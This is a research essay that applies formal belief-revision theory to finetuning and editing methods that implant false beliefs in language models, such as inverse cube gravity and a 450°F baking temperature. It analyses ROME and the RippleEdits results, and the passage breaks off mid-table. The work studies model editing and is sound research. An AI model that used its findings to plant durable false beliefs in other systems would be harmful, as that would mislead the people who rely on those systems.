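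Another objection concerns the requirement that every pair of sentences be comparable, which follows from the first three postulates. By conjunctiveness, either p or q is at most as entrenched as "p and q". By dominance, "p and q" is at most as entrenched as both p and q individually. Transitivity then gives p ≤ q or q ≤ p. A model would therefore need a definite ranking, or an exact tie, between its belief about the right oven temperature and its belief about which league the golfer Dustin Johnson chose.

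The philosophers Lindström and Rabinowicz drop this requirement and let some beliefs be incomparable. An agent may then have several equally reasonable revisions to choose from. If this is also true of language models, two training runs that differ only in their random seed could leave a model with different beliefs without either run being faulty, and one run per implant would be weak evidence about entrenchment. Rott raises a more basic doubt about these orderings. Even if a theorem proves that some ordering fits an agent's revisions, the ordering may not measure how valuable or plausible the beliefs are, so that interpretation needs a separate argument.

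### Repeated revision

AGM's postulates cover a single change, but an implanted belief has to survive whatever the model learns next. Whether it survives depends on how the first revision changes the entrenchment ordering, and Friedman and Halpern see no reason to assume that the relative strength of an agent's beliefs stays the same after the agent learns something.

Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four postulates for repeated revision. The first two preserve the order of the worlds in which the new information is true, and likewise the order of those in which it is false. The other two prevent the first group from losing ground to the second. Their second postulate has a direct consequence for implants:

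If φ implies ¬ψ, then (K \* ψ) \* φ = K \* φ.

If an agent accepts ψ and then learns something that contradicts it, the agent ends up believing what it would have believed if it had never accepted ψ. An ideal agent that accepted the inverse cube law and then learns that it is false should therefore return to the inverse square law and its old beliefs about orbits. In the terms introduced earlier, the agent suppresses the old belief without erasing it, and the new belief fails by reversion. If a model instead mixes the two laws or invents a third, its training has done something that these postulates rule out.

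Whether the original entrenchment still matters after an implant depends on how strongly the agent accepts the new belief. Goldszmidt and Pearl distinguish reports that set a belief's firmness to a given level, all things considered, from reports that shift it by a given amount, whatever it was before. Suppose the gravity implant starts with rank 3 and the cake implant with rank 1, and the agent later receives evidence against each implant that shifts its firmness back by 3. These numbers are invented, but the calculation follows Goldszmidt and Pearl's rules.

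| | Gravity implant | Cake implant |
|---|---|---|
| Rank before training | 3 | 1 |
| Firmness if training shifts belief by 5 | 2 | 4 |
| After the contrary evidence | The agent reverts | The implant survives with firmness 1 |
| Firmness if training sets belief to 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After the contrary evidence | The implant survives with firmness 2 | The implant survives with firmness 2 |

If training shifts belief by a fixed amount, the gravity implant ends up weaker because "not c" was more entrenched to begin with, and the same counterevidence overturns it but not the cake implant. If training instead sets belief to a fixed level, the initial difference disappears. Finetuning on documents has features of both. A fixed number of documents resembles a fixed amount of evidence, but the weight updates also shrink as the model gets better at predicting the documents, which would tend to bring different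 implants towards a common level. The formal theory therefore allows either result, and experiments have to show which occurs.

New beliefs may also be fragile because they are new. Craig Boutilier's conservative revision changes the ordering as little as possible. It accepts each new belief only at the lowest level, so, as Rott observes, the new belief is the one given up in the next conflict. In Darwiche and Pearl's counterexample, an agent sees an animal that seems to be a bird and, on closer inspection, is red. An expert then says that it is a mammal. Under conservative revision, the agent stops believing that the animal is red, although the expert never mentioned its colour. An implanted belief could unravel in this way even if few beliefs depended on the one it displaced. A researcher who wants to attribute the unravelling to the displaced belief's entrenchment should therefore compare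 false implants with equally new true ones.

### How far a language model fits the theory

Some work treats the training of neural networks as belief change. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, studies feed-forward networks whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Such a network computes a set of true-or-false functions, so he can write what it "knows" as belief sets in propositional logic. Each training step moves the network from one collection of belief sets to another.

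Aravanis had earlier modelled these steps with full-meet revision, which is a poor model of learning because an agent that learns something contrary to its beliefs keeps only the new information and its consequences. The 2025 paper instead uses lexicographic revision and a matching form of contraction, both of which satisfy the postulates for repeated change. Lexicographic revision makes every world where the new information is true more plausible than every world where it is false, and otherwise keeps the existing order. The paper shows that these operations can describe the sequence of belief sets that a network passes through in training, but not that anyone could measure an ordering in the network beforehand and use it to predict the sequence. A language model that writes open-ended text also has no comparably small table of inputs and outputs.

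Language models also break several of the theory's assumptions, starting with logical closure, which requires an agent to believe everything its beliefs imply. A model can accept the inverse cube law without working out what happens to the planets. People don't believe all the consequences of their beliefs either, and Levi's answer was that a belief set contains what an agent is committed to believing, whether or not the agent actually believes it. This lets the theory serve as a standard for judging a model, but not as a prediction of what the model will output. Almeida and Casals note that the computations are intractable in the worst case, so even software designed for belief revision can't follow the theory exactly at scale.

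Consistency is a more serious problem. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so an agent whose beliefs are inconsistent and closed under logical consequence believes everything. The theory therefore can't represent a model like the finetuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, which relied on different laws of gravity in different tasks. A researcher could assign the model a separate belief set for each context, but whether the implant survived would then depend partly on which context a question triggered.

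AGM also assumes that after revision an agent always believes what it has just learned. Friedman and Halpern object that observations often have to compete with what the agent already believes. Their example is a scientist who thinks that heavy objects fall faster, drops a heavy book and a light one from the tower of Pisa, and sees them land together. One such trial probably won't change the scientist's mind. Finetuning is closer to this example than to AGM's assumption, because the documents may fail to implant the belief at all. Studies of whether implanted beliefs persist therefore need to separate beliefs that the model never adopted from those it later lost.

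The theory's predictions depend on an entrenchment ordering that stays fixed during a revision and then changes only in ways that the new information justifies. Finetuning adjusts weights that also affect unrelated beliefs, so training a model on cake recipes could change how firmly it holds a belief about golf. The wording of a prompt may also affect which beliefs the model maintains. A researcher who ranks a model's beliefs before implanting a new one would need to rank them again afterwards, using several prompts, before using the ranking to predict which beliefs the next round of training will overturn.

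## Entrenchment as the number of beliefs that depend on a proposition

The idea that a belief is hard to remove when many others rest on it predates AGM and goes back at least to W. V. O. Quine. *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) compares a person's beliefs to a field of force that meets experience only at its edges. When an experience contradicts the system, the person has to revise some statements, and then others that are logically connected to them. Experience leaves a wide choice about which statements to revise, but people tend to disturb the whole system as little as possible. For example, people who expect brick houses on Elm Street and find none change their beliefs about Elm Street rather than their beliefs about physics.

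When Quine called the statements of physics and logic central, he meant that no particular experience bears on them much more than any other does, not that many other beliefs depend on them. A theorem about very large infinite sets is central in this sense, although hardly any other belief depends on it. The number of dependents matters only if we also assume that revising a well-connected statement disturbs more of the system, so that people who want to disturb little will revise it last.

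Quine later developed the picture with Joseph Ullian as a "web of belief", in which core beliefs are harder to overturn than peripheral ones, though any belief can be overturned. Hase and colleagues point out that core beliefs are the best test of a model-editing method, but nobody can say what else should change when one is edited. For example, if the moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Dependents are therefore hardest to count for core beliefs, which have the most of them.

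Gärdenfors's criterion of usefulness, in *Belief Revision: An Introduction* (1992), covers planning and reasoning in general as well as science. Useful beliefs often have many dependents, but the criterion doesn't count them, and usefulness is only one possible source of entrenchment. Doyle's *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992) lists several others, none of which counts dependents: a belief may be more entrenched because it is more specific, more probable, more recent, of longer standing, or from a better authority. Favoring recent beliefs conflicts with favoring long-standing ones.

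Doyle also explains why a count can't replace the formal ordering. An agent that wants to change as few beliefs as possible can't follow a fixed ranking of propositions, because the number of further beliefs it loses by giving one up depends on which others it has already lost. Suppose that giving up A would take five other beliefs with it, and giving up B would take three. The agent should then give up B. But if it has already lost four of the five beliefs that rest on A, giving up A would take only one more, so it should give up A instead.

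### Generative entrenchment

The clearest definition of entrenchment as a count comes from biology. *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability* (Wimsatt and Schank, 2004) represents a developing organism as a directed graph. The nodes are parts, processes or events, and an arrow runs from each node to every node it affects. A node's generative entrenchment is how much of the organism is downstream of it. In the simplest version, this is the number of nodes reachable from it by following the arrows.

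Nodes with more downstream connections should change less over evolutionary time, because a change to them can break more things. In the simplest models, the chance that a change is an improvement falls exponentially with the number of downstream nodes. For example, if each downstream node has an independent 90% chance of still working after the change, the chance that all of them still work is 35% with ten nodes and 0.5% with fifty.

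Wimsatt and Schank tested the idea by modifying a simulation by Stuart Kauffman, who had bred populations of 100 gene networks, each with 20 genes and 20 connections that mutated at random. Every lost connection reduced a network's fitness by the same amount, and after 1,000 generations about 45% of the original connections had been lost. Wimsatt and Schank instead made the fitness penalty larger for connections with more nodes downstream. Their networks lost about as many connections overall, but almost all the losses were among connections with few nodes downstream. The direction of this result was expected, because they had built the larger penalty into the model. The more informative finding is that small differences in the penalty were enough to protect the entrenched connections.

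The analogy with language models is weaker than it looks, because selection protects important connections in these simulations. Networks that lose one leave fewer descendants. Finetuning a model on documents about inverse cube gravity imposes no such penalty. If the documents never mention Neptune, the model can hold beliefs about Neptune that no longer fit its law of gravity without increasing its training loss. Pretraining is more like selection, because it includes text about nearly everything that depends on gravity. The number of beliefs that depend on a proposition might therefore predict how well it survives more pretraining on ordinary text, but not how easily a narrow set of documents can displace it.

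Wimsatt and Schank add that duplicated parts, backups and modular design reduce entrenchment because they make the rest of the organism less reliant on any one node. A language model has backups too. If it learned the length of Neptune's year directly from an encyclopedia, that belief doesn't need the law of gravity as support.

### Whether a belief needs its reasons

This raises an older dispute about whether an agent should keep a belief after losing the reason for it. Foundations theories allow an agent to hold a belief only while it has a satisfactory reason for it, whereas in coherence theories the origin of a belief doesn't matter, only whether it fits with the agent's other beliefs.

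Doyle's own software, the reason maintenance system of 1979, is the standard example of the foundations approach. It stores each reason as a triple (I, O, c), which means "believe c if you believe everything in I and nothing in O", and it holds exactly the beliefs that its reasons support without circularity. Suppose the system holds the inverse square law, and one of its reasons for a belief about the length of Neptune's year is that the law implies it. If a user deletes the law, the system also drops the belief about Neptune, unless it has another reason for that belief, such as astronomers' observations.

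The philosopher Gilbert Harman objected that people don't work this way. Doyle reports that Harman relied on experiments in which people rarely remembered their reasons and often kept a belief after its original evidence had been discredited. Gärdenfors agreed, and argued in a 1990 paper, *The dynamics of belief systems*, that keeping track of reasons takes far more effort than it is worth, because people seldom have to withdraw one. Doyle replied that an entrenchment ordering has to change as the agent's reasons change, so if it captures the same information as the reasons do, updating it should take at least as much effort. He added that a foundations theory can imitate Harman's conservatism by giving each belief a default reason, which holds until someone challenges the belief directly.

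The two approaches suggest different ways an implant could fail. If a model worked like Doyle's system, removing the inverse square law would also remove every belief supported only by the law, so the model couldn't use those beliefs to restore it. The threat to the implant would come from the law's supporters, the beliefs from which the model could infer the law again. If a model instead kept beliefs after losing the reasons for them, as Harman's subjects did, all the beliefs that had depended on the law would remain and conflict with the implant.

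The dispute also affects how dependents can be counted. AGM's belief sets contain all their own consequences, so infinitely many beliefs follow from each one and a count of dependents is useless. Gärdenfors describes an alternative, the belief base, a finite list of beliefs that generates the rest. But two bases can generate the same belief set. The base {p, q} lists q separately, while the base {p, if p then q} derives q from p. Agents with these bases believe the same things, but q depends on p only for the second agent. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) argues that the usual coherence reading of AGM fails because of a similar problem. It proves that four theses associated with coherentism are incompatible with logically closed belief sets, and attributes the conflict to ignoring which beliefs an agent has derived from others. A list of what a model believes therefore doesn't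 determine how many other beliefs depend on each one.

### Dependents and supporters

Doyle takes an example from Gärdenfors that helps separate a belief's dependents from its supporters. An agent believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and that Oscar is wearing his hat. Someone then persuades the agent that it isn't raining.

If the agent had only inferred from the rain that Oscar was wearing his hat, it should drop both beliefs, which leaves no evidence of rain. If Oscar wears his hat in all weathers, the belief about the hat stays but is not evidence of rain. The hat is evidence against the new belief only if the agent saw it and also thinks that Oscar rarely wears it in dry weather. A dependent belief can therefore help restore a displaced belief only if it also supports that belief, meaning that the agent holds it on separate grounds and its truth would be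 surprising if the displaced belief were false.

Neptune's orbit meets both conditions. Neptune is about 30 times as far from the sun as Earth. Under an inverse square law, a planet's year grows as its distance from the sun to the power 1.5, which gives Neptune a year of about 164 Earth years. Under an inverse cube law, it grows as the square of the distance, which gives 900 Earth years. A model that retains the true figure, about 165 years, can use it to infer the original inverse square law.

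Some beliefs support a proposition without depending on it. "Most cookbooks say 350°F" is good evidence for 350°F, but it would remain true even if those cookbooks were wrong. The model may therefore hold many beliefs that count against the cake implant, even if few of them depend on 350°F being correct. A researcher who counts only dependents would miss this and might wrongly conclude that the implant failed for reasons unrelated to the model's other beliefs.

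The number of dependents also varies with what replaces the old belief, so it has to be counted for a particular replacement. Changing the exponent in the law of gravity from 2 to 3 contradicts most of astronomy, but changing it from 2 to 2.0000001 contradicts almost nothing that a model is likely to remember. Gärdenfors gives a similar case, in which a database contains the belief that all European swans are white and someone traps a black swan in Sweden. The database could drop the generalisation entirely, or keep a weaker version that excludes only the trapped bird or only some Swedish swans. Hase and colleagues note that many edits don't specify a replacement at all. For example, an edit might say that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street without saying where they live instead.

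### The entrenchment that an implant acquires

Training can also create beliefs that depend on the implanted one. A model trained on the synthetic documents for the cake implant may learn that professional ovens have a 450°F setting, that pastry courses teach the higher temperature, and that maintenance budgets allow for the extra heat. These beliefs fit the implant better than the belief it replaced. A mechanistic edit such as ROME adds none of them.

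An implant should be more likely to last if it is entrenched itself, and more likely to unravel if the belief it displaces is entrenched. Teaching the model a single consequence of the implant can change the entrenchment of both. Suppose the documents teach that Neptune's year lasts 900 Earth years. If the model stops believing the true figure, one fewer belief depends on the old law and one more depends on the new law. But if the model keeps both figures and gives whichever one the question suggests, the old law remains as entrenched as before. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF adds associations more reliably than it overrides them, so this second outcome is a real possibility.

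A comparison between SDF and ROME can't isolate this effect, because SDF also involves far more training. A cleaner experiment would hold the number and length of the documents fixed and vary how many of the implant's consequences they spell out. If the entrenchment an implant acquires matters, the model trained on more consequences should keep the implant longer, even when tested on consequences that no document mentioned.

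### What researchers can count

No one can list all of a model's beliefs, so any test needs a measurable stand-in for the number that depend on a proposition. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) provides one by treating a model's knowledge as a graph of facts. An edit's ripple effects are the facts the model must add, change or delete to match the world after the edit, and the number of these facts is the edit's severity. Changing Rome's country from Italy to France is a severe edit because it also changes the Colosseum's country, the language people speak in Rome and many other facts. Giving the musician Prince a new sibling changes only a few facts about his family.

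An edit's severity, meaning the number of its ripple effects, is close to the number of beliefs that depend on the edited proposition, and it appropriately applies to replacing one fact with another. The full set of ripple effects is usually too large to list, so Cohen and colleagues test only facts within two steps of the edited subject or object. That works for an edit about Prince's family but not for one about a law of physics, which affects calculations that a graph of facts doesn't contain.

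A measure that is easier to compute is the number of links an entity has in a knowledge graph. Cohen and colleagues sort the entities in Wikidata, a public database of facts, into ten groups by the number of facts attached to each, which they describe as a measure of popularity. They expect edits to popular entities to be more severe in general. But most of an entity's links may have nothing to do with the edit. For example, Prince's link to his mother stays the same when an edit gives him a new sibling. One of the tests in their benchmark checks that such facts do *not* change. Popular entities also appear more often in training text, so facts about them may persist because the model was trained on them many times, regardless of what depends on them.

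Both measures describe how facts are connected in the world, but a model may connect its beliefs differently. In 2021, Hase and other colleagues proposed belief graphs, which measure the connections inside a model. The researchers change one of the model's beliefs, check which of its other answers change, and draw an arrow from the changed belief to each of those answers. An arrow does not necessarily mean that the model infers the second belief from the first, because changing the weights can also disturb unrelated answers.

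| Stand-in | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Facts that should change after a particular edit | Researchers can list only the nearby ones |
| Links in a knowledge graph | Facts attached to the same entity | Many links are irrelevant to the edit, and the count tracks popularity |
| Belief graph | Answers that do change when the belief changes | Some of the changes may be accidental damage |

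A high score in a belief graph may even predict that a belief is easy rather than hard to replace, because the model's other beliefs change with it. If changing a model's belief about the law of gravity also changes its answer about Neptune, that answer no longer contradicts the implant. The dependents that threaten an implant are those that should have changed but didn't. Their number is roughly the severity of the edit minus the number of dependents that changed correctly.

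Two facts show how these measures can differ. The first, that the *Mona Lisa* hangs in the Louvre, is one of the best-known facts about any painting, and its subject and object both have many links. But if the painting hung in Madrid, little would change beyond some museum guides and travel plans. The second is the value of the permittivity of free space, a constant that sets the strength of the electric force. Few people could state it, but if it were twice as large, a hydrogen atom would be twice as wide, removing its electron would take a quarter of the energy, and almost all of chemistry would change. If an implanted false belief about the *Mona Lisa* unravels sooner than one about the constant, popularity is the better predictor. The opposite result would favour severity, provided that the model can do the physics and the two false claims were about equally plausible to it before training.

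A whole-number count also leaves out how strongly one belief bears on another. In an example from Hase and colleagues, learning that an animal is a vertebrate rather than an invertebrate should change one's confidence that it is venomous, but it is hard to say by how much. A hundred weak dependents like this could matter less than one strong one, such as a measurement of an orbit.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses "belief entrenchment" in yet another sense, to mean a model's tendency to update in favour of what it already believes, whatever the evidence. A perfect Bayesian reasoner's current belief shouldn't predict the direction of its next change, so the score is the slope of a regression of the change in belief on the initial belief. If a model moves from 80% to 90% on one question and from 20% to 10% on another, the slope is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33, while a Bayesian's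 expected slope is zero. The score describes how a model reasons across many questions and doesn't count the beliefs that depend on a proposition. This tendency could still distort a test of the dependence idea, since a model that favours its current beliefs would also favour a false one that training had just put there.

### From more dependents to more unravelling

The guess that well-connected beliefs are harder to overwrite for good rests on an argument with three premises:

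1. After training, the dependents of the displaced belief stay in place.
2. The model brings them to bear when it considers the implanted claim.
3. It settles the conflict in their favour.

If all three premises hold, an implant that contradicts more dependents should unravel more often. But the premises are hard to satisfy together. Dependents are most likely to stay in place when the model doesn't connect them to the claim that training changed, but then it may never use them to reject that claim. The argument works best if training changes beliefs one at a time but the model can later reason about them together. Such a model would give the implanted answer when it responded quickly and revert to its original belief when it had time to think. Slocum and colleagues found that extra reasoning made little difference, which gives reason to doubt the second premise.

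The third premise can fail even when the model notices the conflict. A model that believes gravity follows an inverse cube law and that Neptune takes 165 years to orbit the sun could conclude that it has misremembered Neptune's orbital period. Giving up either belief would resolve the conflict, so the outcome depends on how confident the model is in each one and on how many other beliefs are involved in the conflict.

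Bayes' rule shows how the number of dependents could matter. Suppose that training leaves the model with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the implant, and that each dependent it uses as evidence favours the old belief by 3 to 1. This ratio is modest because the model's recall of the dependent may be wrong. If the dependents are independent evidence, the odds in favour of the implant after n of them are 99 to 3ⁿ.

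| Dependents consulted | Odds, implant to old belief | Probability of the implant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 2 | 99 to 9 | 92% |
| 4 | 99 to 81 | 55% |
| 5 | 99 to 243 | 29% |
| 6 | 99 to 729 | 12% |

The implant is still favoured with four dependents but not with five. It could therefore look secure in short tests and then fail quickly once the model's reasoning includes a few more dependents. Even if stronger training raised the initial odds tenfold, to 990 to 1, seven dependents would be enough to overturn the implant. Changing the dependents themselves is more effective. If the documents had made one of the five favour the implant by 3 to 1, the odds would be 297 to 81 and the implant would survive.

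Whether an implanted belief persists depends on how many dependent beliefs the model uses when answering, which may be far fewer than exist. If the model never uses more than three, an implant that contradicts a thousand beliefs is no less likely to persist than one that contradicts three.

### Shared causes and auxiliary assumptions

The calculation also assumes that each dependent provides independent evidence, but five facts about orbits from the same astronomy textbook would not. If the last four facts added nothing to the first, the odds would stay at 99 to 3. If the first fact favoured the old belief by 3 to 1 and each later one by only 1.2 to 1, the model would need to use 21 dependents instead of five to overturn the implant. A few dependents from separate fields could therefore threaten an implant more than many from the same field.

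A deeper difficulty comes from the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem, who argued that scientists can test some hypotheses only together with background assumptions. Quine extended the point to all beliefs, and concluded that a person can keep any belief by changing their other beliefs drastically enough. An inverse cube law predicts a 900-year orbit for Neptune only if nothing besides the sun's gravity has a large effect on the planet's motion. A model that gives up this assumption can keep both the new law and the old orbit. The synthetic documents might even provide a way to do this, since a universe context can include a mechanism that keeps the Earth's year at 365 days.

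One such assumption can neutralise any number of dependent beliefs. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 50 that, if the implant is true, some unknown mechanism makes every orbit look as it would under the old law. The observed orbits are then at least one fiftieth as probable under the implant as under the old law. Together they can favour the old law by at most 50 to 1, however many orbits the model considers, so an implant that starts at odds of 99 to 1 stays ahead at 99 to 50 or better.

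The cake implant is easier to reconcile with what the model already knows. The model can explain its memory of successful cakes at 350°F by supposing that home ovens run hot or that amateurs settle for worse cakes, or it can dismiss the old temperature as common but mistaken advice, as Qwen did in one of its chains of reasoning. An excuse for the inverse cube law would have to account for the tides, the moon and the paths of spacecraft as well as the planets, and the model could notice it failing on any of these. If dependents do make implants unravel, the number of separate excuses the model would need to explain them all away may be a better predictor than the number of dependents.

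## Whether the dependent beliefs change when one fact is overwritten

The argument that dependent beliefs bring back a displaced one assumes that training leaves the dependents unchanged. But a model trained on inverse cube gravity might change its figure for Neptune's orbit from 165 years to 900, which supports the implanted belief, or lose the correct figure and answer 40 years, which fits neither law. Most of the evidence on which of these happens comes from research on knowledge editing, whose standard tests at first barely covered dependents.

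### How researchers score an edit

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 false statements to which models assign low probability, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". Efficacy, the first of their three scores, is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer (medicine) a higher probability than the old one (physics). Generalisation is the same share for rephrased prompts. Locality is how often the model still prefers the old answer when prompted about similar subjects for whom it is correct, such as other physicists. All three scores are necessary, as the results for GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) show.

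| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Finetuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Finetuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Plain finetuning made the model prefer the new answer for about 60% of the neighbouring prompts. Limiting the weight changes protected the neighbouring answers, but the edit then often failed when the researchers reworded the prompt. ROME did well on the original, reworded and neighbouring prompts. Its score on the neighbouring prompts was close to that of the unedited model, which also gets some of them wrong.

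None of these scores measures whether facts that ought to change do change. If an edit changes Pierre Curie's field to medicine, a consistent model would have to revise or explain its belief that he shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics, which would be very odd for someone who worked in medicine. Yet a method can get full marks by changing only his field. It gets no credit for also revising the prize, and it loses marks if the change also affects other physicists. Researchers who choose methods by their locality scores may therefore choose ones that leave dependent beliefs unchanged.

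Results were more mixed in longer passages of generated text. After the ROME edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie collaborated with a fellow physician, Joseph Lister, and that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit clearly affected more than one sentence about Curie, but the model made up the details. Meng and colleagues warn that even after a successful edit, a model will generate plausible new claims with no basis in evidence.

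### What the ROME equation changes

The formula for ROME's new matrix Ŵ solves a constrained least-squares problem. Let the columns of K be the keys that a module already stores and the columns of V the matching values. ROME looks for the matrix that

minimises ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*.

The solution takes four steps.

1. The method assumes that the original matrix W was already the best fit to the stored pairs, so WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.
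2. Adding the constraint, with a vector of multipliers Λ, gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ.
3. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and therefore Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.
4. The constraint then fixes Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

From this one can work out what the edit does to any other key k. The module's output for k changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

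The last fraction is 1 for the edited subject and 0 for a key unrelated to it once C has adjusted for common directions. The edit's effect on another subject therefore depends on how similar the two keys are. If "gravity" and "Neptune" have dissimilar keys, editing the law of gravity barely changes the module's output for Neptune, even though Neptune's orbit depends on that law.

ROME may also change facts about the edited subject that should stay the same. Moving the Space Needle to Paris replaces the whole vector that the module produces for "Space Needle", and the model may also use that vector to retrieve the tower's height or architect. To limit the damage, Meng and colleagues choose a v\* that makes "Paris" likely while keeping the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were. This helps preserve the model's knowledge of what kind of thing the Space Needle is,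 but does not directly protect its knowledge of the tower's height. Based on the equation, we would therefore expect ROME to change too little about other subjects and too much about the edited one.

A dependent belief can remain unchanged even when it only reverses the edited sentence. Meng and colleagues note that GPT stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

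### Whether it helps to find the fact first

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit using their causal tracing procedure, which scrambles the subject's name and then restores internal states until the right answer returns. On average, edits worked best in the layers where restoration helped most, which they took as evidence that those layers store the facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether the same relationship holds for individual facts.

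They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew, and applied ROME at nine different layers. They measured an edit's success by how far it raised the probability p of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before).

The tracing effect is the fraction of the true answer's lost probability that restoring a layer brings back. In one example, scrambling "Space Needle" cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a layer raised it to 0.5, the tracing effect would be 0.499/0.922, or about 0.54.

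If an edit works by replacing the stored fact, the tracing effect and the rewrite score should rise together. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, their correlation was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

Part of the reason is that ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much of the variance unexplained, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

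Hase, Bansal and colleagues suggest that a model gathers information about a subject over many layers, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, the old fact could remain elsewhere in the weights after a successful edit and might still support the old beliefs that depend on it. They didn't test dependent beliefs, and they used only short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

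*The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) measured how much each component of GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B contributed to the old and new answers before and after successful edits. In both models, attention modules in the middle and late layers contributed most to the new answer, while attention and feed-forward modules together made the old one less likely. The edits seem to suppress the old fact rather than erase it, but measuring contributions to the answer for one prompt doesn't show whether another prompt could recover the old fact.

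### What happens to the ripple effects

Cohen and colleagues designed their benchmark, RippleEdits, to test the facts that earlier scores left out. It draws on 2,000 facts recently added to Wikidata, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular entities, with about 19 to 27 test questions per edit on average. The questions fall into six groups, illustrated below with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe.

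| Test | Example | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Yes |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Yes |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Nicholas Carminowe? | No |
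| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

The first compositionality test uses questions about the new object of the edit, and the second uses questions that refer to the edited subject through another entity. In both, the model has to combine the edit with a second fact. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions for which the model could recall the relevant facts beforehand, so failures aren't simply due to missing facts.

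ROME, MEMIT and a third method, MEND, averaged between 38% and 66% across the models tested. Subject aliasing raises those averages, because accuracy on it was never below 86.8%. For GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, accuracy was 26.5% on logical generalisation and about 38% on each compositionality test. Accuracy on relation specificity was 37.6%, so the model lost most of the facts about the edited subject that it should have kept. As one might expect from ROME's equation, the edit changed too few of the facts that depend on the edited one and too many of those that don't.

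Edits to facts about popular entities left more of the logical consequences wrong than edits to random facts did. On GPT-J, ROME's accuracy on logical generalisation was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for facts about popular entities. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular entities are harder because more facts depend on them. A wrong answer about a dependent fact isn't always the old answer, so the lower accuracy doesn't by itself establish the premise that an edit to a well-connected belief leaves more evidence against itself.

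Cohen and colleagues read 200 failures for each combination of editing method and model to see what kinds of mistakes the models made.

| Model | Old answer | No answer, such as "unknown" | Wrong or unrelated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-NeoX | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| LLaMA | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |

The old answer survived in only about a quarter of the failures. The share is probably higher among dependent beliefs, because the sample also included questions whose answers should have stayed the same, and keeping the old answer to those wouldn't count as a failure. Even so, the edits seem to have damaged many dependent beliefs without updating them. A model that answers "unknown" about a dependent belief can't use it as support for the overwritten belief.

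Cohen and colleagues also tried leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. Averaged over the three sets of facts, this beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA. These models could therefore work out many of the new fact's consequences when the prompt stated it, so much of the inconsistency after a ROME edit must come from the way the edit changes the weights.

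The same methods look no better in newer tests. Cao and colleagues ran 120 of the edits to popular entities on Llama 2 7B. ROME succeeded on 99% of the edited facts but on only 20% of the questions in the first compositionality test and 4% in the second. MEMIT scored 98%, 18% and 3%. Steering the model's activations in the layers that promote the new answer raised the second compositionality score to 25% but lowered the first to 7%, and only 82% of the edits succeeded.

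### Comparison with an ideal Bayesian agent

RippleEdits mostly tests consequences that follow for certain, but many dependent beliefs only become more or less probable when a fact changes. To get exact answers for these, Hase and colleagues created an artificial world in their 2024 paper on the problems with model editing. They took entities such as people and places from Wikidata and defined five dependencies between their properties. For example, where a person studied affects their likely occupation. They then generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about this world and trained a small language model on them from scratch.

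They fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. It counts how often each claim appears, starting from one imaginary observation of every possible answer, and treats an edit as up to 1,000 further observations. For an occupation, it averages over the places where the person may have studied:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school), summed over all schools.

As a made-up example, suppose that 60% of people from the new university and 10% of people from the old one are politicians, and that the edit makes the agent 95% sure that a person went to the new university. The agent should then put the probability that the person is a politician at 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 57.5%.

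Hase and colleagues made each edit by finetuning a rank-one LoRA adapter. They were most interested in edits that change the Bayesian agent's best answer about a dependent fact. One such edit changed where the writer Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation in this world from Hollywood producer to politician.

| Question | Agreement with the Bayesian agent before the edit | After the edit |
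|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
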